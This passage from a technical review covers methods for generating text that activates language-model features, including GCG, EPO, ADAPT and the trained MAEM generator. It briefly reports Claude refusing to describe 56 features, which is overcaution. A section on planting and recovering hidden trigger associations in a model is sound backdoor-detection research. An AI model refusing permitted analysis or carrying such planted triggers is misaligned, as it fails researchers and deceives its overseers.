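Hand-written text was less help in measuring whether a feature responds to everything its description covers. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure because unbiased text about a concept is difficult to generate. They made only a basic check, running the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

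Dataset examples don't reveal a feature's effects, so Templeton and colleagues also relied heavily on steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the addition feature on while the model read a multiplication function, it answered that 1 times 2 was 3 and explained that the function added its inputs.

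Steering shows what an active feature causes, whereas an optimized input shows what activates it. In a model that writes text, a feature's effects are easy to observe and often more useful to know than what activates it. This probably made researchers more willing to do without optimized inputs, even though steering can't show whether grass contributes to a ball feature's activation.

### Sparse autoencoders on images

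SAEs and language models became popular in interpretability at the same time, so it's hard to say which displaced optimized inputs. SAEs trained on vision models help separate the two effects, because images are much easier to optimize than text.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network the Circuits project had studied. The paper shows features with both photographs and an optimized image, for the same reasons *Feature Visualization* gave in 2017. Gorton took the photographs from ten equal ranges of activation to avoid the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues had found, and made the optimized images with the 2017 procedure.

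For curves, Gorton added the drawings that Cammarata and colleagues had used. InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons leave gaps, which are angles to which no neuron responds strongly. Some SAE features matched the known neurons, and others filled several of these gaps. The SAE also split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles into one feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose. This change, which optimized images alone would not have revealed, suggests that the mixed feature was partly a fault of the SAE.

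SAEs therefore don't rule out optimized images. But InceptionV1 was the most favourable network for such images, and even there the tools needed fixing. Gorton used *Lucent*, the adaptation of Google's original library, and found that its copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalization layer, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected this before making any images.

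Other work on SAEs and images used only real pictures. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used photographs to score more than 70 million vision units, including some SAE features. At the 2023 study's rate of three processor-hours per unit, making optimized images for all of them would have taken about 24,000 years of processor time.

Templeton and colleagues had a much smaller task, which required only a few images. They had trained their SAEs only on text, but many of the features also responded to images, which Claude 3 Sonnet accepts as well. They illustrated this with images chosen by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. The difficulty of optimizing text didn't apply to images, but they may have had no reason to optimize any, since a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is enough to show that a feature for the bridge also responds to images.

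## Searching for text that activates a feature, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, interpretability researchers had adopted a search that replaces one whole token at a time, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. They use the gradient to estimate which replacements might increase the feature's activation, then run the model to check which ones do. Every text they test consists of real tokens, so the result doesn't have to be rounded to the nearest tokens.

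### Swapping one token at a time

The search first writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's own embedding. Looking up the embedding would give the same result, but a lookup has no gradient and a multiplication does. One backward pass through the model therefore yields a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, and E_w is the embedding of token w, the estimated gain from replacing token t with token w is

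(E_w − E_t) · g.

The unit in the earlier example computes max(0, x + y − 1). If the search starts from "pet" at (0.4, 0.4), the ReLU is flat, so the search has to use the value before it, x + y − 1, whose gradient is (1, 1). Switching to either "cat" or "dog" should raise that value by an estimated 0.35. When the search tries them, each gives an activation of 0.15, whereas rounding an optimized embedding had led back to "pet".

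The estimate is exact in this example because x + y − 1 is a plain sum. In a language model, the new embedding may be far from the old one, and many nonlinear layers lie between it and the unit, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The search therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist tokens, such as the 512 with the highest estimates at each position. It then picks some replacements from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each resulting text, keeps the text with the highest activation, and repeats. Zou and colleagues published this procedure in 2023 as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for purposes other than interpretability.

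### Trading activation against fluency

A search for high activation alone tends to end in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to reward fluency as well. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), solves

maximize a(x) − λH(x), where H(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

over texts x of n tokens. Here p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it, so H, the mean cross-entropy, is low for predictable text. An H of 3.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 33 per token, and an H of 8 to about 1 in 3,000. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile average 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as within the normal range.

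The number λ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency. These four prompts, as researchers call the optimized texts, all activate one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model:

| Prompt | Mean cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
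| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

With λ = 0.1, the last prompt scores 10.13 − 0.77 = 9.36 and the first scores 7.34 − 0.35 = 6.99. With λ = 1, the first scores 3.86 and the last 2.45. The two prompts swap order at a λ of about 0.66, but this value differs from unit to unit, and nobody knows it beforehand.

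EPO therefore keeps eight prompts, each selected for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step, it creates 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, and picks the best of all 256 variants for each λ. The same variant can be picked for several values of λ, because requiring eight different variants worked much worse. After 300 steps, which take about 200 seconds on one GPU, the prompts range from fluent text with modest activations to garbled text with high activations.

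Changing one token at a time can leave the search stuck. Suppose a unit responds to "Los Angeles" and the current prompt contains "San Diego". Reaching "Los Angeles" takes two swaps, and the intermediate text, "Los Diego" or "San Angeles", is less fluent and may not activate the unit any more strongly. To get unstuck, EPO picks a λ at random every 30 steps, keeps only the best prompt for that λ, and rebuilds the population from it. The prompts get worse at first but are usually better than before within ten steps.

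### What EPO found in Pythia

Thompson and colleagues studied the neuron in the table most closely. It responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds even more strongly to combinations that people rarely write, such as "i.e. for example". This suggests that the model detects several phrases separately and adds up the evidence. The researchers searched 500 million tokens of the Pile for dataset examples and found no such combinations. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the dataset examples did.

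These results took 60 runs from different random starts, at 200 seconds each, or more than three hours of computing. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Almost all the prompts that activated the neuron above 5 were about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5. A researcher who ran EPO once and got 2.4 could easily have misjudged what the neuron responds to.

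Another neuron, in layer 3, remained hard to describe even though EPO again produced higher activations than the best dataset example. Its prompts contained list numbers such as "1:", the word "depending", and words for components such as "modules".

Many tokens in a prompt may contribute little to the activation. To see which tokens mattered, the researchers swapped in alternatives at each position and measured how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while a neuron in layer 17 also depended on earlier ones. *Evil twins are not that evil*, a study of machine-optimized prompts for six language models, found that the last token is often intelligible and has a strong effect. It also found that a small share of the earlier tokens can be deleted, probably because they remain only to fill the fixed length set by the search. Those prompts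 were not optimized to activate internal features, but the Pythia experiments also fixed the length, at 12 tokens.

EPO can also optimize text for other targets, as long as they are differentiable. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that would make the model predict "dog" next, they had to reject prompts containing "dog", because the search often repeated the word. One of the more fluent results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which starts with the French word for "animals".

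They also compared EPO with a search of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher activations when any text was allowed, but the dataset examples did slightly better once EPO was limited to prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. For these directions, EPO's advantage therefore came from text unlike anything in the corpus. Such text can reveal unusual behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of what a direction does on ordinary input.

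### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested the method on SAE features. Their results cover 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, and a later revision of the benchmark also lists features of a Llama model. They chose features that differ in three ways:

- Density is the share of tokens that activate the feature. They counted less than 0.1% as low and more than 0.5% as high.
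- Vocabulary diversity is the range of words that activate it, from a single word to many related ones.
- Locality is how concentrated the activation is. A local feature responds sharply to one token, while a global one, such as a feature for French, can be active over a whole paragraph.

Each property has three levels, which gives 27 combinations, and the researchers picked at least two features for each combination. They looked for interesting features and left out the most and least common ones, so the collection is varied but not a random sample.

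They also extended EPO in two ways to let it change several tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 steps and writes new ones that might activate the feature more strongly. It receives no description of the feature, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts. EPO then continues from its suggestions. In the "San Diego" example, GPT-4o could replace the whole name at once.

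EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the rest, and LLaDA rewrites the others. In a 36-token prompt, about 16 tokens stay and about 20 are replaced. The frozen tokens preserve what the search has found so far, and the new ones make the text more fluent.

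The benchmark counted only prompts with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because lower values often mean the prompt repeats the same word. The upper limit is generous, as it allows a typical probability as low as about 1 in 8,000 per token. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o the feature's dataset examples and its description from Neuronpedia, and asked it to write activating text directly.

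| Method | Features on which it beat the dataset examples | Average activation (best dataset example = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.6 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.8 |
| GCG | 69% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 0.45 |

The averages look less reliable than the percentages. No dataset example should score above 1 on this scale, but one scored 35.4, so at least some of the reference values were wrong. The percentages compare methods on the same feature, so the reference value cancels out.

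Both extensions improved somewhat on plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting did better on 60% of features and worse on 37%. EPO-Assist did better on 57% and worse on 38%, but the 95% confidence interval for the 57% figure, 47% to 66%, includes 50%. Both extensions had their largest gains on features that respond to many different words, where there are more ways to combine activating words in one prompt.

The prompts also corrected misleading impressions of two features. One feature's dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Recent celebrities may simply be more common in the corpus. The other feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia. Text that GPT-4o wrote from this description activated the feature only weakly, while the EPO methods found that it responds mostly to the number "1". Graham and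 colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often such corrections occur.

A separate task shows that a fluent prompt can still produce the target output in an unintended way. The methods had to rewrite one sentence in a short story so that the model would predict a particular word. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO wrote a sentence mentioning shingles, so the model predicted the skin condition. In 8 of 20 stories that the researchers inspected, EPO inserted the target word itself. The same problem doesn't apply exactly to SAE features, since any text that activates a feature is part of what it responds to. But a word that activates a feature in an odd context may not be typical of what usually activates it.

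### ADAPT

To study why these searches fail, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. The final activations differed by a median of 20% of the feature's highest dataset activation. A starting prompt written by a language model led to higher activations than a string of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Success therefore depends a good deal on the starting prompt and on which swaps the search happens to try first.

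The gradient was also a poor guide. Replacements that raised the activation were almost as common near the bottom of the shortlist as near the top, although the largest increases came disproportionately from the top. The researchers also tried tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at a given position. Many of these raised the activation even though the gradient ranked them very low, and most of the lowest-ranked ones were punctuation or formatting.

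Their method, ADAPT, addresses each of these problems. To find a good starting point, it runs three beam searches. A beam search begins with many short texts, extends each with likely next tokens, keeps the extensions with the highest activations, and repeats. ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, so if it added tokens only at the end, the search for a feature that responds to "foo" would add "foo" over and over and never improve the words before it. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

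The main search then changes tokens, using GCG's gradient shortlist in about half the steps and choosing from tokens to which the model assigns high probability in the rest. The steps that use high-probability tokens need no backward pass, so ADAPT can keep more prompts during them.

ADAPT also keeps its prompts varied. The prompts from the three beam searches form three groups, and each group keeps its best prompts even if another group has better ones. The remaining places go to the prompts that improve most on their own group's previous best, with a cap on how many of these places each group can fill. Otherwise, small variations of one early success could fill every place. The groups also give the user several independent examples for the same feature.

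Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Activations are typically much larger in later layers, so they divided each prompt's activation by that of the feature's top dataset example. They also checked where the prompt would rank among the top 15 dataset examples. ADAPT had or tied for the highest average ratio in all six layers. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of features, EPO on 79%, and BEAST, a method that uses only beam search, on 84%. GCG worked better in early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which helps explain why ADAPT, which combines gradients and beam search, did well throughout.

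GCG also beat EPO on 63% of these features, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO had beaten GCG on 92%. However, *ContextBench* gave GCG one prompt per run and ignored results outside its fluency limits, while Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts and compared activations regardless of fluency. EPO also maintained six prompts, but these tend to become variations of one another, so it explored less. Neither result shows that one method is better for every purpose.

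The same group tested whether rewarding fluency helps the search. A penalty on disfluent text might keep the search from getting stuck, as some regularizers did for images. When they added one to GCG at four strengths, stronger penalties led to lower activations. ADAPT avoids much of this reduction by introducing its penalty gradually, so that the penalty has little effect early in the search.

ADAPT can also look for text that activates two features at once, much as *Feature Visualization* did with images. If the activations are a and b, it maximizes

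(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, but activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, so the search strongly favors text that activates both features. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. A corpus may contain few passages that activate both features. The search fails for some pairs, for instance when each feature needs a different word in the same position.

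### Harder targets

Search methods can now find text that strongly activates many SAE features, but they did poorly at matching whole activation vectors. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 64 vectors that Qwen3.6-27B had produced while reading real text, and searched for new text that would produce a similar vector. They measured cosine similarity after subtracting the model's average activation. GCG averaged 0.39 and EPO 0.40, compared with about 0.56 for the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. GCG beat the corpus on 20% of the targets and EPO on 12%.

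Matching a vector is a different problem from activating one feature. A text can activate a feature for magnets whatever else it mentions, but the vector at a token reflects all the information the model represents there, so unrelated content lowers the similarity. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to the two searches because they maximized the similarity without subtracting the average. Each search had only one random start per target, although EPO took more than 15 minutes per target on a much faster GPU than the one used for Pythia. A language model that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained to write activating text does much better on this task.

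### Whether the prompts help anyone understand a feature

Most of this research measured activation and fluency, which do not show whether a reader understands the feature. Graham and colleagues had five people rate the fluency of 80 texts and found a correlation of 0.94 between fluency and low cross-entropy. That supports cross-entropy as a measure of how natural a text sounds, but the raters did not have to work out what any feature responds to.

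Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of whom was an author, judge prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The prompts came from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT, and the raters weren't told which method had produced each one. They rated ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than the others. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65), though this may be because some features are both easier to activate and easier to recognize.

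The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Regularizers had been essential for images, but garbled text still consists largely of recognizable words, so a reader may spot "magnet" even when the words around it make no sense. However, the experiment tested only one penalty strength, and other features may depend on whole sentences.

The raters also saw an explanation written by the researchers and a set of dataset examples for each feature before judging whether the prompt showed the same pattern. Someone who knows that a feature responds to magnets will notice "magnetism" in a string of unrelated words, but a person who sees only the string might guess something else. The scale was also based on the assumption that the dataset examples were correct, so a prompt that revealed something they had missed, like the famous people from the past in *ContextBench*, could earn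 at most a 4.

A better test would follow the Tübingen experiments on images. One group of people would see only optimized prompts, another only dataset examples, and a third both. All three groups would then predict which of two new passages activates the feature more. The studies of EPO, *ContextBench* and ADAPT did not include such a test. In the image experiments, higher activations did not lead to better predictions.

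Automated interpretability would make the comparison much easier, but Cardoso and colleagues leave it to future work. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran such a test on text from their trained model. Descriptions based on that text were worse than those based on corpus passages, but the test did not include prompts from token-swap search.

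## Models trained to write activating text, 2026

A token-swap search starts over for every direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues (November 2026) moved most of this work into training. Their Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM) is a language model that takes a direction as input and writes short texts to activate it. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then write texts for a new direction in seconds.

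### Training on another model's activations

De Schamphelaere and colleagues started from two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available language model. One copy, the subject model, stays frozen and is the model they want to understand. The other copy becomes MAEM. To give it a direction v, they add v to the residual stream at a placeholder token, just after the second layer:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ v/‖v‖,

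where r is the stream's value at that token. The formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of r, so that the direction is neither too faint to notice nor strong enough to drown out everything else.

MAEM then writes a text x, and the researchers run x through the subject model without adding anything. If h_t(x) is the vector of activations in layer 42 at token t, the text's score is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x)).

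A text's score is the highest cosine among its tokens. A three-token text with cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores 0.7, and the first two tokens influence that score only by affecting the activations at the third.

In the first stage of training, MAEM learns to predict text from a direction, using 8 million pairs of directions and texts. In half of the pairs, the direction is an activation vector that the subject model produced while processing a web page, and the text is the short passage it had just processed. The other half come from an SAE with about 2 million features, and their texts are dataset examples. Each feature supplies its decoder direction dᵢ, which the SAE uses to rebuild the layer's activations, and its encoder direction, which holds the weights that compute the feature's activation. At this stage, MAEM is therefore largely learning to imitate the results of corpus search.

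The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no example texts. At each step, MAEM writes eight texts for each of 2,048 directions, and the subject model's activations determine their scores. Training makes the texts that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty of 0.00025 for each token after the eighth discourages padding, so 40 extra tokens have to raise the cosine by at least 0.01 to offset their penalty. Over 300 steps, MAEM wrote about 4.9 million texts.

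This approach avoids the problem that text is discrete, because it needs only a score for each finished text, not a gradient with respect to the tokens. The reply to a commenter on a 2021 course project had suggested much the same approach.

The reward has no term for fluency, but the texts are easy to read. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, assigns them a slightly higher probability per token than the real passages that produced the target activations. MAEM started as a model that writes fluent text, which probably acts as a regularizer. The researchers have not tested how much further the reward could increase before the writing deteriorated.

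### Cost and strength

MAEM takes 3.35 seconds to write 64 texts for one direction on an H200, a data-centre GPU. GCG took 274.5 seconds to write a single text and EPO took 932, or 82 and 280 times as long. These ratios exclude training time. If training had taken 1,000 GPU-hours, for example, MAEM would have saved that much time after about 13,000 directions compared with GCG, or 3,900 compared with EPO. Someone with only a few directions to study benefits if another group has already trained a MAEM for the same subject model, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues have released theirs.

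Corpus search is still faster than MAEM for a whole dictionary of features. Searching 10 million tokens for 512 directions in one pass took 54 minutes, or 6.3 seconds per direction. Covering all 131,072 features of an SAE would lengthen the pass only slightly, whereas MAEM would need about 122 hours to write 64 texts for each feature, or 15 hours to write eight.

MAEM's texts were much better than corpus passages at reproducing activation vectors, the task on which GCG and EPO had done poorly. On 486 vectors from unseen web pages, a single MAEM text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76, and the best of eight reached 0.82. The best passage in 10 million tokens of corpus text reached 0.57. For a vector from the token "R&D" in a sentence about the cost of solar modules, MAEM wrote several sentences about the costs of solar and wind power, ending with "the promising future R&D".

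Each doubling of the corpus raised the average for corpus search by about 0.025. Nobody has checked whether this trend continues, but if it does, corpus search would need about ten more doublings, or a corpus of about 10 billion tokens, to match the best of eight texts from MAEM.

The reinforcement learning and SAE directions all came from English web text, so the researchers also tried 21 other kinds of text, including other languages, computer code and mathematics. For each kind, they compared MAEM with a search of up to 10 million tokens of the same kind. MAEM did better on 12, worse on seven, and the other two results were inconclusive. The seven included Hindi, Thai and two languages for computer-checked proofs. For the proof languages, about a third of the target passages appeared word for word in the corpus, which helped the search. In Hindi and Thai, such copies were too rare to explain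 the result.

High-scoring text may also be in the wrong language. A language classifier identified only 36% of the top texts for Greek targets as Greek, compared with 84% of the corpus passages. The classifier may have been less accurate on short texts, but MAEM may also have found text in other languages that produces similar activations.

### Identifying steering vectors

High similarity is useful only if the texts help someone understand a direction. Steering vectors are a good test because researchers usually know what they represent. They are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. For each concept, they averaged the activations over 48 texts that express it and subtracted the average over 48 texts that don't.

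Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from a list of ten. It was right 95.8% of the time with MAEM's texts and 61.4% with the top corpus passages. With one text, the figures were 93.7% and 42.8%. MAEM had never trained on steering vectors.

Real text would have worked if the search had found the right passages. When the judge saw eight real texts already known to express the concept, it was right 99.4% of the time. But a search has to find such passages using only the direction. For a vector that represents wanting to remove safety precautions to be more helpful, the top passage was about the Torah. MAEM generated a passage in which Nikola Tesla regretted restrictions on the efficiency of machines because they limit "the good that could be done".

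Results were worse for concepts from code and mathematics, at 69.5% and 42.1%, though still better than corpus search. Concepts about form can be hard to recognize. For "structured lists", all 64 of MAEM's texts were lists, but the items were about politics, and the judge chose based on the content. Choosing from ten options is easier than naming a concept without help, and the judge was a language model, so the test doesn't show how well people would do.

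### Recovering planted associations

In another test, the researchers planted 48 associations in the subject model. One made it continue with "rage, hate, destroy" after the word "Norway". Each association was a small change to the weights with a read direction, which determined when the change took effect, and a write direction, which determined what it added to the residual stream. The researchers aimed to recover the trigger from the read direction and the planted words from the write direction.

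The table shows the share of 16 texts that contained a correct word. The corpus was much larger this time, with 10 million passages of 32 tokens each (320 million tokens).

| Direction | MAEM | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| Write direction, trigger is an ordinary word | 85% | 2% |
| Write direction, trigger is a three-digit code | 21% | 2% |
| Read direction, trigger is an ordinary word | 69% | 49% |
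| Read direction, trigger is a three-digit code | 0% | 5% |

All the numbers look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers tried each direction both ways and kept the version that gave the better answer. They did this because reversing both directions of an association leaves it unchanged. The corpus figures for ordinary words also cover only 16 of the 32 associations of that kind. But neither issue could account for a gap as large as the one in the first row.

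For the write directions with ordinary triggers, MAEM named the planted words about forty times as often as corpus search, but its texts activated the directions less. Its best texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.066, compared with 0.088 for corpus search, which reached 0.065 even for random directions. MAEM must therefore have extracted the concept from the direction and written about it, much as a model trained to describe directions would.

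De Schamphelaere and colleagues say an advantage of MAEM is that anyone can check its texts by running the subject model on them. In this case the check would have been misleading, because it would have favoured passages that almost never mention the planted words. The result is good evidence that MAEM can reveal what a direction means, but not that strongly activating text is what reveals it.

### Strong activation and missed features

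For SAE features, the researchers tested 512 entries of a dictionary that MAEM had not seen in training. They gave it each feature's encoder direction v, because the feature's activation at a token is

max(0, cos(v, h) ‖v‖ ‖h‖ + b),

where h is the layer's activation vector at that token and b is a constant. A higher cosine helps, but so does a longer h, and MAEM's reward ignores length. Suppose ‖v‖ is 1 and b is 0. A token with a cosine of 0.35 and a length of 60 gives an activation of 21, while one with a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 90 gives 27. MAEM's reward favours the first.

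At least one of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and 31% of the time at least one activated it more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of real text. With 64 texts, these figures rose to 94% and 46%. In *ContextBench*, EPO beat the dataset examples on 95% of features, but with a different model, features and set of examples. The researchers did not run GCG on these 512 features. In an earlier run with other features and another version of MAEM, GCG reached higher cosines, so a slow search may still find stronger text for a single SAE feature.

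Most failures involved rare features. In the rarest quarter, eight texts activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with 97% or 98% in the other three quarters. MAEM did much worse on unseen features from the SAE with about 2 million entries, where success rates ranged from 18% in the rarest quarter to 79% in the most common. The researchers suggest that features in the larger dictionary are narrower and therefore harder to activate, but they haven't tested this.

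Suitable text can exist even for rarely active features. In a separate sample of about 2,000 features, those that MAEM failed to activate were active a median of 2,760 times in 61 million tokens. Many of these features depend on a position in some structure. A feature might respond to the third cell of a table row, and its direction may not encode that a table has to come first. MAEM failed on 25% of features for lists and tables and 38% of those for fixed templates, but on only 1.6% of features for topics.

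A language model given 16 passages from the corpus, but not the feature's direction, wrote text that activated 84.5% of the rarest features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that some features are hard to activate for any model given only their direction. They also trained MAEM further on passages that activate the features it had missed. In their main sample, MAEM then activated 26 features it had previously missed, but it failed on 304 that it had previously activated.

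### Strong examples, narrow descriptions

Automated interpretability gave the clearest result against MAEM's texts. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a description of each feature from 16 examples, then used it to sort 40 new corpus passages, half of which activated the feature. With descriptions based on MAEM's texts, it identified 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% with descriptions based on corpus passages. It also correctly rejected more of the non-activating passages with the MAEM-based descriptions (99% against 91%), so those descriptions were accurate but too narrow.

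One feature responds to reports of scientific findings. MAEM's four strongest texts all describe an analysis that found many known things, mostly chemical compounds. The strongest has an activation of 17.0, above the corpus maximum of 15.7. Claude used texts like these to describe the feature as a template about computational analyses that identify "dozens" or "numerous" compounds. Its description from corpus passages about epilepsy genes, a cancer drug and newly detected variants was broader, and covered words such as "found", "revealed" and "detected" wherever a text summarizes results. The broad description sorted 88% of the test passages correctly, and the narrow one 62%.

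An invented formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature computes

a = 10d + 3q + 3c,

where d is 1 if the text contains a verb of discovery, q is 1 if it contains a word like "dozens", and c is 1 if it mentions compounds. The feature counts as active above 5. The best text has all three and an activation of 16, so a model that earns more reward for stronger text will put all three into nearly every example. A reader then can't tell which of them the feature needs. "The survey revealed a gap" has an activation of 10, but a description that requires dozens of compounds would reject it.

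The quantity and the compounds are correlated, as the ball and the grass were, but here optimization creates the correlation, because each one raises the activation. As *Feature Visualization* correctly argued, everything in an optimized input can have a causal role, but a detail that adds to a strong response may be unnecessary for an ordinary one. Dataset examples produce weaker activations and vary more, so comparing them tends to reveal which details don't matter.

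To measure this variety, the researchers used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. It starts from the similarities between all pairs of texts, written as a matrix K with ones on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λ_k are the eigenvalues of K divided by the number of texts k, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Two identical texts score 1, two completely unrelated ones score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. Sets of eight texts from MAEM scored 2.2, compared with 2.9 for the top eight corpus passages.

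Choosing the 16 most varied of MAEM's 64 texts, instead of the 16 strongest, raised the share of recognized passages only to about 40%. If all 64 texts show the same side of a feature, selecting among them cannot reveal its other sides, so the training would probably have to change. *Feature Visualization* added a diversity term for the same reason in 2017, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest something similar for MAEM.

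Their test favours corpus passages in some ways. The 40 test passages came from the same kind of text as the corpus examples, and the researchers did not also test the descriptions on MAEM's texts. The corpus examples also contained nearly twice as many tokens. Claude refused to describe 56 features when shown MAEM's texts but only six when shown corpus passages, so the two sets of descriptions cover slightly different features. Still, the gap was about as large for passages that strongly activate a feature as for those that barely do. It should have been much smaller for the strongly activating passages if MAEM's texts had failed only to show weak responses.

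### Agents that experiment on neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used constructed text mainly to test descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions from the results. The study, which Nick Cammarata co-wrote, follows his essay reinterpreting the cat and car neuron.

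The study tests its descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model uses the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting the simulated activations in its place undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
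- A model writes new text from the description. The resulting text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last comparison used a thousand times as much text as the corpus search in the main MAEM experiments. Early work with GPT-4 had used model-written text in much the same way to correct explanations, but here one measure of success is whether the written text outperforms text from the corpus.

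A description that leads to a record-breaking text captures something that strongly activates the neuron, but it may still be incomplete. The narrow description of the scientific-findings feature would probably pass this test, since text of exactly that kind had already activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus, yet the description missed most of the passages that activate it. Predicting activity in ordinary passages would expose the omission if the test included the full variety of passages that activate the neuron. Comparing those passages with random text makes the test easy, however, because even a wrong description can often tell the two apart.

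Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones to explain. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass increased the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activations by their role in the network's computation, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. If so, showing only strong activations is less misleading for these neurons than it would be if weak activations mattered more. But strong activations can still be varied, as the scientific-findings feature shows.

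Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL, where the 2023 project had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Neel Nanda worries about incomplete explanations. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Text that activates one neuron very strongly would not reveal such a combination.

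The choice of text may also limit the conclusions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the study but points out that an original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A description can predict a neuron perfectly on ordinary text and still fail in those situations, and text written from that description may not reveal the failure.

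Neuroscientists have a similar problem when choosing images to show animals. According to Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce use an image generator to study neurons in the primate visual system. In the usual experiment, researchers choose pictures of faces, trees or houses and record the responses. Wang warns that calling a neuron that responds to a cat a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because people choose and interpret the pictures using their own visual intuitions and may miss the pattern that matters. In the new method, the neurons' responses guide the properties of the generated images. Erhan and colleagues made a similar argument for optimized inputs in 2009, and it is stronger for animals because they can look at far fewer pictures than a network can process.

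### Explanations without examples

Another approach does without examples altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the second keeps only its earlier layers. If h is the original vector, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training minimizes the average of

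‖h − R(z)‖².

The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of active features. The output is already a description, so nobody has to interpret a list of top examples.

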